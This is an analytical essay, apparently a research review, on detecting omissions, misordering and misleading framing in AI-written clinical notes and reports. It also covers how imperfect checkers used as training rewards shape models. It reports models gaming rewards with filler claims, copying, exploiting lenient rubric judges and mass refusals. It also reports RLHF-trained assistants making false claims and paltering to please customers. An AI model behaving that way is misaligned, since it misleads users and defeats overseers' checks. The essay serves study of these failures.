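The prompt catches more problems than the pipeline and costs about 5 cents a note instead of 45. But it returns only a score, so someone has to reread the note to find the problem. The pipeline identifies the missing fact and quotes the transcript, so a doctor only has to check, for example, whether the note records the patient's allergy to a particular antibiotic.

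The pipeline could do well because it resembles the procedure that built the test. Both start by having a model list the facts in a transcript, so the pipeline's list may resemble the answer key. Fox and colleagues point out that a cruder recipe, with its own prompts and a different model listing the facts, had a similar paired score. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. The cruder recipe is better evidence that listing the facts helps, because the physician was one of the researchers and reviewed only ten notes.

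The pipeline is also worse at detecting invented facts, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. Its paired score on added or altered facts was 0.66, below all eight ordinary judges, while the fact-listing prompt scored 0.98 on the same pairs. A company that used the pipeline would still need a separate check for false statements.

### How much a pass is worth

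These rates are an improvement, but a note that passes may still lack something important. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes are missing a fact. At the rates in the table, the pipeline would flag about 49 of them, along with 22 complete notes, so roughly 70% of its flags would be right. About 151 of the 929 notes that passed would still be missing a fact, so a pass would lower the chance of a missing fact from 20% to 16%. With the fact-listing prompt, the chance would fall to 14%.

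In Hochberg's model, incentives depend on how much less often a monitor catches the less visible kind of cheating, so even partial detection changes them. A checker that catches 90% of false statements and no omissions leaves a gap of 90 percentage points. Catching 37% of omissions would reduce the gap to 53 points, which still far outweighs the effort of leaving out a sentence.

The test notes were unusually tidy, since each flawed copy had one planted error and was otherwise complete. Fox and colleagues also ran the pipeline and the prompt on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A separate review had confirmed a missing fact in 87 of these and found no reportable problem in the other 174. With the settings from the main test, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a missing fact and 22.4% of those with no reportable problem. The prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

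Some of these apparent false alarms may be real gaps that the review didn't count because its standard was too lenient. Raising the threshold for a flag lowered the prompt's detection rate to 32.2% and its false alarm rate to 5.2%, close to its original performance. The researchers didn't adjust the pipeline in the same way, so they haven't shown that it can produce few false alarms on real notes. However, in 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, the facts it named included the one the review had found missing.

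### Which missing facts matter

A checker can catch more omissions by treating more facts as essential. When Fox and colleagues had the pipeline flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%. But the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes routinely leave out supporting facts.

Doctors also leave information out of their notes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six cases of missing information. For each case, the researchers checked notes that six physicians had written by hand, and the same item was missing from 21 of those 36 notes. The researchers took this as a sign that the items weren't very important, although several doctors can overlook the same important thing.

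*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, treats deciding what a record can safely omit as a matter of judgement. The pipeline still relies on that judgement but moves it to an earlier step, where someone can inspect it. Without written guidance, two leading models barely agreed on how important each detail was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written guide, two models from different families reached 0.66. Some of the increase may come from using different models and details, but the guide at least gives reviewers something specific to dispute.

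### A fact that survives in the wrong place

Both methods missed nearly every case in which a note was missing the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the prompt flagged four.

Suppose a doctor finds a tender spot in a patient's abdomen. The note should record this under "Examination", and may mention it again under "Assessment" as the reason for a suspected diagnosis. If the scribe includes it only under "Assessment", a checker that tests whether the note mentions the tenderness will still pass the note.

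That may be the right answer. A doctor who reads the whole note will still find the information, so many of these cases may not strictly be omissions. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs that Fox and colleagues built, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Someone who reads only the examination section would conclude that the doctor found nothing. The same error in an allergy list could be dangerous.

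They suggest checking each section separately, with questions such as "Does the examination section record the tenderness?" They haven't tested this. It might work well for medical notes, which have standard headings, but an essay or a research report has fewer fixed places where a reader expects a particular fact.

Part of the problem may also be how the pipeline uses its verdicts. With a Gemini-family model as the checker, the share of listed facts found in the note distinguished these notes from clean ones somewhat better than chance, at 0.64, but the rule about critical facts still caught none of them.

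### Whether people notice what is missing

Human reviewers may not share the checkers' particular difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, but they cite a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the other errors.

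These physicians missed most errors of both kinds and weren't especially bad at catching omissions. They caught about the same share of omissions as the two automated methods, although the texts and tasks were different. A company that adds a human reviewer mainly to catch omissions can't assume that one reading will be enough.

Having the source may help reviewers catch omissions, and the higher detection rates come from easier conditions. Fox and colleagues cite Bedi and colleagues (2026), in which clinicians with the source document found 50.4% of omissions. They also cite Shen and colleagues (2026), in which twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in radiology reports, averaging 61.8%. A missing word often leaves an odd sentence that a careful reader can notice without knowing anything about the patient, whereas a note that omits an allergy still reads normally.

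None of these figures covers facts that are kept but put under the wrong heading. If people miss these misplaced facts as often as the automated methods do, improving the layout of the notes may help more than improving the checker.

### Turning order into a question

Misleading framing is harder to capture in a checklist than omissions are, because a text can mislead even when every statement is true and nothing is missing. The order of events is an exception. Zheng and colleagues built MontageLie, a benchmark of reordered stories, and DoveScore, a checker that scores order separately.

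DoveScore splits a text into descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and events, such as "Dr Lin resigned". It checks each against the source. It then sorts the confirmed events twice, once as they happen in the source and once as they happen in the text, and counts the pairs that come out in a different order. Write E for the share of events that the source supports, D for the share of descriptive facts that it supports, and O for the share of event pairs in the right order. If a is the share of all the facts that are events, the score is

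a × E × O + (1 − a) × D.

If a text contains eight events and two descriptive facts, all true, a claim-by-claim checker gives it a perfect score even when the events are in the wrong order. Eight events form 28 pairs. If the text reverses seven of them, 21 of the 28 are in the right order, so O is 0.75 and the DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.80.

On MontageLie, DoveScore's average AUC was more than 8 points higher than the best earlier checker that split texts into parts. This supports the general idea, since adding a question about order let a checker detect something that separate fact checks had missed. The practical gain is smaller, because DoveScore was only about one point ahead of a plain LLM judge that read the whole summary, and slightly behind it on the hardest lies.

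Subtle lies may remain difficult to catch because the formula can score them above accurate texts. If the text in the example reverses only three of its 28 pairs, it scores 0.91. If the checker wrongly rejects one of the eight events in an accurate text and gets everything else right, that text scores 0.90. As with the clinical notes, averaging hides a single important error among many correct details. A rule that flags the reversal of particular pairs, such as a violent act and the breakup that followed it, might work better, but someone would first have to identify those pairs.

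A checker can also catch some misleading wording by looking for a missing fact. "The drug halves the risk of a stroke" is less misleading if the summary also states how small the risk was to begin with, so a checker can look for that figure. Wang and colleagues do something similar for news articles. Their system has a language model sort omissions into types, and its instructions include the example of leaving out comparative data to exaggerate or downplay a statistic. This approach helps only when adding a particular fact would correct the impression. It doesn't cover a report that contains every fact but gives a minor benefit three pages and a serious risk one line.

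### Rival conclusions

Reviewers need to ask a different sort of question to catch a poorly chosen conclusion. In the kidney-stone report, all the figures were right and the recommendation followed from the totals. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to ask how the treatments compare among patients with stones of similar size.

Critic models and debate are two ways to raise such questions automatically. A critic reads a finished report and lists objections. In a debate, one model defends the recommendation, another argues for an alternative, and a judge decides between them. A model rewarded for defending treatment A has reason to point out that A succeeded more often both for small stones and for large stones. This adds the missing comparison as factual claims that a claim-by-claim checker can verify.

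Whether a critic catches omissions depends largely on whether it works out its own answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in answer keys and asked language models to review them. The models noticed wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check each listed answer in turn, but to notice a missing answer it first has to think of that answer itself. A critic that only rereads the kidney-stone report has the same difficulty, but an opponent that starts from the patient data might try the comparison by stone size.

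Running several independent analyses would make it more likely that at least one splits the patients by stone size. If each has a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Copies of the same model aren't independent, though, and may all overlook the same thing. When Chen and colleagues had models repair their own answer lists by generating more candidates and checking them, the repaired lists were no better than the first attempts.

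A rival analysis also doesn't settle which conclusion is right. A debater could just as easily argue for splitting the data in a way that distorts the comparison, such as by complications after the operation. Debate can give the judge the relevant facts, but the judge needs to know enough medicine to recognise a misleading split. The tests on clinical notes don't show how well debate works here, because they measured the detection of single missing or false facts, not of bad recommendations.

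### Where the list comes from

Checking for omissions against a list works in clinical notes because the transcript limits what could be missing. A summary of a single trial report has a similar limit. Without such a source, a checker has to get its list from somewhere else, and each alternative has gaps.

One way to check for omissions is to work out from the question what an answer must contain. *Beyond Omission* (2026) does this without a source document, comparing three models' answers in English and Bengali. It lists the information each prompt requires and marks an item as critical if its absence alone would create a material risk or defeat the task. The number of missing critical items did not differ between the languages, but two of the models covered the required content clearly less well in Bengali. The two results can differ because an answer can mention an item and still get it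 wrong or say too little about it. A checker should therefore test whether each item is correct and sufficient, as well as whether it is present.

A question also leaves out whatever the person asking didn't know to include. For example, a hospital that wants to compare two kidney-stone treatments might not mention stone size.

Other people's reports can sometimes fill that gap. *Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects misleading news. For each article, it retrieves three mainstream reports from the preceding seven days. A language model compares every sentence of the article with every report and writes a short phrase naming a fact that the report contains and the sentence lacks. A second model uses these phrases, the article and the reports to classify the article as real or as misinformation.

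On macro-F1, which weights both classes equally, the system scored 78.6% in English and 88.7% in Chinese. These scores were 2.56 and 2.84 points higher than those of Wang and colleagues' system, which labels the type of omission instead of writing out the missing fact. Removing the retrieved reports lowered the score by more than 4 points in each language.

However, the test scored only the final classification, so it doesn't show how often the system found the right missing fact. It also provides little evidence about long reports, because the English articles averaged fewer than two sentences. Any two articles on the same event will contain different facts, so a system that finds those differences must still identify which ones would change a reader's mind.

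The last resort is to have a model write the list from its own stored information. Chen and colleagues tested a very simple version. They gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked either whether a single word fitted the rule or which of the 15 did. From the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen2.5 family, scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging single words and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing all the words that fitted. The models could express the rule accurately, since the short programs they wrote for it scored about 0.99.

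Newer models can overcome this weakness by reasoning before they answer. For GPT-5.1, reasoning reduced the difference between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. But the task had an exact rule that the model could apply to each word, and no comparable rule identifies everything a review of a medical treatment should mention.

Writing tests for code is closer to that situation, because the model has to work out the requirements from a description and some examples. Models in the study wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, often because the tests imposed unstated requirements. Reasoning made one of Anthropic's Opus models better at writing tests but didn't help GPT-5.1.

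Chen and colleagues partly remedied this by running each test suite on a program known to be correct and discarding the suite if the program failed. The remaining suites wrongly rejected at most about 5% of correct programs, compared with 58% to 92% before this filtering. Only 5% to 39% of the suites remained, but correcting the expected results in the faulty ones made several times as many usable.

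This remedy catches requirements that shouldn't be there, but not ones the model forgot, because a correct program will also pass a test suite that is missing tests. A developer can look for forgotten requirements by running the tests on programs with known faults, but this covers only faults that somebody has already thought of.

Open-ended research often has no equivalent of the transcript or the known-correct program. If someone asks an AI system whether a new treatment is worth funding, a fact that would change the answer may be in a paper that neither the system nor its checker has found. To write a complete list of what the report should mention, the checker would have to do the research better than the system did.

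## What happens when a checker supplies the training reward

Checking finished work against an incomplete checklist can miss flaws, but it doesn't create them. When the score is used as a training reward, it also changes the model, and the theory about teachers and contractors predicts that whatever the checklist leaves out will get worse. Researchers have tested this by training language models on several kinds of reward and measuring qualities that the reward didn't cover.

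Most of these experiments compare a trained model with the same model before training. Only a few include a second training run without the check, which would help show whether the check caused a decline.

### Rewarding supported claims

At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer factual questions at length from memory. They based the reward on VeriScore, after cutting the time it needs per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. If the program extracts T claims and finds support for F of them, the main part of the reward is

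F/(T + 1).

The reward is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, or the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. The added 1 prevents the model from getting a perfect score by stating a single safe fact. If every claim is supported, a response with one claim scores 0.5 and a response with ten scores 0.91.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding two terms to the reward. The first rewards detail by adding a small multiple of log(1 + F). The second rewards relevance by adding 0.1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer. They then had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

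| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

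Training on precision alone made the answers more accurate and more detailed, yet GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the reward for detail improved accuracy and detail further but lowered the win rate against the original model to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model was including more general statements, which were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

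The second and third rows are close to a proper test of displacement, because the model and questions are the same and only the reward differs. However, at the weight used in the third row, going from 30 supported claims to 38 raises the detail reward by only about 0.002. An incentive this small may not explain the whole difference between the two runs, and some of it could be chance.

The relevance term had a clearer effect: adding it to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. This supports the idea that developers can close a gap by adding a check, at least once they have noticed it. The term didn't fully solve the problem on the hardest questions. Training with it raised the average number of supported claims per answer from 7.8 to 20.2, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original only 47.1% of the time. The model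 had no search engine and probably didn't learn many new facts from the training, so I expect some of the extra claims are padding.

No people checked these results. Chen and colleagues used different language models for the training reward and the final comparison. This reduces the risk that the model only learned one judge's preferences, but the two judges may have some preferences in common.

### Filler, refusals and one-word answers

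Amatya and colleagues retrained the same model with each of five published methods for making answers more factual, including Chen and colleagues', and compared the results on common tests. They call true statements that don't address the question "filler claims."

One of their models, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The claim-checking part of the reward gave this answer 0.93. If the model had stopped after saying it didn't know, the answer would have contained no claims and scored 0/(0 + 1), or 0. The relevance term, which this run left out, could have added at most 0.1, so the honest short answer would still have scored lower.

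Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies that Amatya and colleagues' version of this method produced. But that doesn't show that the reward caused it. All the methods that wrote long answers produced filler in between 36% and 46% of their biographies, so this method was at the low end. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered its precision on biographies by 4 points, compared with 7 for the untrained model. On a set of more varied questions, the order reversed, with losses of 15 and 13 points. (These losses are probably too high, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the decisions to remove a claim.)

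The training was also too short to test the method properly. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward barely rose, so the trained model shows little of what the reward encourages. The result shows that the checker gives credit for filler, but not how much filler full training would add.

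None of the five methods substantially improved on the untrained model. The method from Chen and colleagues made one small but statistically significant gain, on biographies, after the filter removed irrelevant claims.

Two of the other methods had a different problem. KnowRL rewards short answers to factual questions with 2 points if they are correct and −1 if they are wrong, and gives 1 point for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average. Declining therefore pays better whenever p is below two-thirds. (A further part of the reward, for facts in the model's reasoning, changes this calculation slightly.)

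Amatya and colleagues tested the model that KnowRL's developers had released on 500 hard questions. It declined to answer 93% of them, compared with 10% for the model it was trained from. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the calculation leaves out refusals, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Wrong answers also fell, from 440 to about 33, which some users may prefer. Training with this reward doesn't always lead to so many refusals. When Amatya and colleagues followed the published recipe, their model declined only 0.2% of questions near the end of training, while runs with other settings ended up declining nearly all of them.

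FAITH, another of the five, produced biographies that averaged three words. They had the highest precision of any method but the lowest F1@K, because they contained only 0.4 supported claims on average. The model's answers had already shrunk from 274 words to three before reinforcement learning, during training on examples with very short answers, and the reward did not lengthen them.

A fourth method, FLAME, ranks answers to factual questions by their precision and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. Its developers reported no loss of helpfulness. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced it with a much larger 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 54.2 for factual biographies against 51.6 for standard training, but an LLM judge preferred its answers on general instructions only 37.7% of the time. They had to substitute their own reward models for unreleased ones, which may explain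 part of the difference from the original result.

Models that answer from retrieved documents can take another shortcut by copying sentences, because a copied sentence always has support in its source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models trained on rewards for faithfulness to their sources exploit those rewards by copying, and that common defences "only move the hack". Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that penalties from a monitor can also change the form of reward hacking.

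### Rewarding items on a rubric

Claim checkers reward accuracy but judge relevance poorly. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied have almost the opposite problem, since they mostly reward an answer for including things.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. GPT-4o mini judged the answers in one set of runs, and GPT-OSS-120B judged them in the other. GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

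Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far the model was exploiting the judge's mistakes by examining criteria that the judge had just started to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. On medical questions, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

The weaker judge often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. It also credited points that the answer only implied, or accepted a remark on the right topic in place of the specific claim. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in similar proportions. The proportions barely changed during training. The model gained more reward from the same weaknesses, with no sign that it was moving to new ones.

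Results were similar on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weaker judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a better judge was enough. They had the panel of three models compare answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the one trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it marked the answers against the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged them without the rubrics.

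| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers left out less but contained more mistakes, so we would have missed the gaming if we had looked only for omissions.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a clear style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and less than half of that came from criteria that required the judge to verify correctness. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all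 the ways it could go wrong.

During training, the model's score on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its score on safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add advice to see a doctor to almost any medical answer, even without any other information about the subject.

### Longer answers and more mistakes

The fall in factual correctness is hard to interpret because the answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The panel scored answers by their number of errors, giving about 5 for one or two minor errors and about 3 for three or four. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims will contain one error on average, and an answer with 30 will contain three. The longer answer would score about two points lower even though its claims were just as reliable.

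Among the model's answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for what to include tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient who reads a longer answer is still worse off for seeing more false claims, but the increase isn't good evidence that the model had become more likely to get any given claim wrong.

The instructions to the panel also favoured the original model. Judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but a panel told to care mostly about coverage might have reached a different overall verdict. The drop in conciseness, which was much larger than the others, would be harder to explain this way.

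The comparison between the two training judges is more informative about displacement. Better marking of the listed criteria more than halved the fall in overall quality, although the rubrics and their gaps were the same. In a comparison of all four training runs, the overall rating on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. If stricter marking of the listed criteria pushed gaming into everything else, overall quality should have fallen further with the stronger judge.

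One likely reason is that the weaker judge gave credit for loosely related material, so padding earned more reward. On medical questions, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weaker judge and 2.8 times with the stronger one. With a more accurate judge, the model has to do more real work to earn each point, which can improve qualities the rubric doesn't mention.

These models were small, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. They repeated the weaker judge's medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and found a similar rise in wrong credits, but they didn't report the comparison with and without rubrics for those models. All the judges were also language models. On questions that human experts had marked, the panel members agreed with the experts about as well as the stronger training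 judge did, so some of the credits counted as wrong may have been reasonable disagreements.

The analysis of the rubrics is also correlational. To show that the 90.2% weight caused the decline, somebody would have to train the same model on rubrics that give errors more weight. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler change. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from each question's rubric before calculating the reward. Within a step, they still scored all the answers to a question on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable.

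Yang and colleagues were trying to use dropout, which leaves a criterion out on some training steps, to stop shortcuts that work on every question. A model that opens each answer with a bulleted summary will always satisfy the criterion "well-organized", whatever the summary contains. With dropout, that trick earns no reward on the steps when the criterion is missing. The same answers still score higher on average over many steps, but the reward becomes noisier for answers that score higher because of a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains why the method works.

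GPT-4o mini supplied the reward for training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, periodically marked their answers to questions from other benchmarks. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, its score from Claude on HealthBench's hard questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%.

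Dropout slowed the fall in scores. With half the criteria removed, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 30.1% on those medical questions, compared with 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% on research questions, compared with 50.4%. The research score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The gains were less consistent in smaller models, and one of them gained nothing on medical questions when half the criteria were removed.

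Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens random removal. If two criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which worked better at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones, a method some of the same researchers had helped develop, did slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

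Some of the gains were in content whose absence a careful reader would notice. On research questions, the stronger judge considered 64.8% of the criteria about limitations satisfied, up from 52.4%. But it was still grading against rubrics, so its scores can't show whether the model became more concise, or more accurate on points that no criterion mentioned. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

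### Rewarding human approval

Human reviewers can notice problems that no rubric lists, but a reward based on their approval has gaps too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The paper reports that training made the models better at convincing people but not better at the tasks.

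This result now looks doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They also point out that the programming reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not from people. The programming experiment is therefore evidence about weak tests more than about human approval.

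An appendix to the original paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that when the researchers rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, correctness improved but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the reward had ignored the explanations, which were mostly unconvincing and left people unsure whether to trust the answers. This fits the idea that training neglects qualities outside the reward, even when the reward is accurate. This experiment may also have some of the same bugs, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

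*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about approval. The study compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction, using a simulated shop where an assistant helps a customer choose a product. The assistant can see some or all of each product's features, but the customer sees only the price. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase.

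The model also made many more false or unfounded claims. Liang and colleagues varied the information the assistant had about a feature the customer had asked for, and recorded how often it claimed that the product had that feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8b.

| What the assistant knew | Said yes before training | Said yes after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
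| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A program with access to the product's details could catch nearly all the errors in the last two rows. They are claims that the model had no reason to believe or that the information in front of it contradicted, not omissions or misleading framing. Other tests suggest that the model hadn't become confused about the facts, because its estimates of what was true changed much less than what it told customers.

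Liang and colleagues separately measured paltering, misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In one of their examples, an assistant says a fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. After training, paltering increased by 57.8% in the shop and by 7.9% and 4.1% in two other sets of scenarios.

Paltering also seemed to do more damage. Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much worse customers' choices were when an answer contained each kind of misleading language. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed just over 0.5. But the regression had no separate term for plainly false statements, which became far more common at the same time. If the answers that paltered also tended to contain false statements, some of the harm attributed to paltering came from those statements.

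GPT-o3-mini identified the paltering, and Liang and colleagues compared its labels with those of 1,500 people in two studies. Its labels matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the kind of language. But people often disagreed about what counted as misleading, so the exact rates are uncertain.

This training didn't penalize false statements, so it can't show that such a penalty pushes a model towards misleading truths. Falsehoods and paltering increased together because both made customers happier. Training like this gives a model little incentive to mislead with true statements when a false "yes" works just as well.

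### Which qualities suffer

The experiments agree that qualities tend to decline when the reward doesn't measure them well, but they disagree about which qualities those are.

| What the reward paid for | Accuracy | Amount covered | Relevance or overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims and detail (Chen and colleagues) | Better | Better | Worse |
| Supported claims and relevance (Chen and colleagues) | Better | Better | Slightly better |
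| Correct short answers, with credit for declining (KnowRL's released model) | Fewer wrong answers | Far fewer answers | Not measured |
| Items on a medical rubric (Mahmoud and colleagues) | More false claims | Better | Worse |
| Customer satisfaction (Liang and colleagues) | Worse | Not measured | Higher ratings from customers |

A model leaves out more when it can avoid penalties by saying less, and leaves out less when a rubric lists what to include. Its claims become more accurate when a program looks up each one, but can become less accurate when the reward mostly counts items. A developer looking for a trained model's likely weaknesses should therefore start with what its reward left out, rather than assume they are omissions or framing.

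"Amount covered" is also a crude measure of omission, because it ignores which facts are missing. Chen and colleagues counted supported claims, and Mahmoud and colleagues asked judges how much of the topic an answer covered. Neither group measured whether the missing facts were mostly unwelcome ones. A model answering a general medical question usually has no bad news about its own work to leave out, so these experiments are better at detecting incomplete answers than selective omission of unwelcome facts.

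The shop would suit a test for selective silence, because the assistant knows things that could put a customer off. Researchers could make a comparison that none of the experiments here made. They would train two copies of the same model for customer satisfaction and, for one of them, add a program that penalises any claim the product's details contradict. They would then measure how often each copy misled customers with true statements or left out a feature the customer had asked about. If the copy with the fact-checker did so more often, that would be displacement in the strict sense.

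## What is still wrong in work that passes its checks

Training experiments measure how a reward changes a model, while audits of finished work measure the faults left for a doctor, programmer or researcher to find. An audit can show where those faults are, but usually not why they are there. If a model leaves out a patient's allergy, for example, the omission looks the same whether the model overlooked it or had learned that nobody would notice.

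### What clinical notes leave out

Three audits of AI-written clinical notes found that omissions were the most common kind of error. According to Fox and colleagues, they made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, had ChatGPT-4 write notes from recorded consultations. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes in a simulated setting. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of fourteen simulated visits to five scribes and graded each note against a list of key elements.

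Omissions can make up most of a note's errors even when the note records most of the facts correctly. Suppose a visit establishes 40 important facts, and the note records 34 correctly, gets one wrong and leaves out five. The note is right on 85% of the facts, but 83% of its errors are omissions. A short summary of a long conversation has more opportunities to leave out a fact than to misstate one.

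Omissions can make up a much smaller share of errors when the task has fixed fields to fill in. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that recorded patients' medication histories using images as well as speech. The scribe made 46 errors in 2,160 data points, and 10 of them (22%) were omissions. The images and the fixed fields may both have helped.

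Clinicians also leave a lot out. In one of the two collections of clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues audited, 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies with the transcripts (56%) were missing facts. That share is close to the low end of the range for AI notes, even though these clinicians were not trained against a claim-by-claim checker. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* also describes omission as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. The high share in AI notes is therefore not evidence that penalizing false statements leads models to omit more. Showing that would require comparing models trained with and without such a penalty.

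Commercial products still make checkable errors too. Fox and colleagues also ran 142 consultations through three scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. About 31% had at least one confirmed failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A program that compared the notes with the transcripts could catch that error.

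### Missing steps in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured omissions in advice instead of notes. The researchers built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as an error of commission. An error was severe only if all three gave the action the most extreme rating.

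In the current version of the study, which covers models from 2026, Wu and colleagues focus on 20 language models and four clinical search tools. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions.

For comparison, the study also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It made potentially severe errors in 37% of cases, and all its errors were omissions. A high share of omissions can therefore come from doing too little, without any attempt to win approval. Among the real systems, those with lower overall scores had a higher share of omissions among their severe errors. We might expect the opposite if removing visible errors had shifted the remaining faults toward omissions. But the overall score counts omissions, which could produce much of this pattern.

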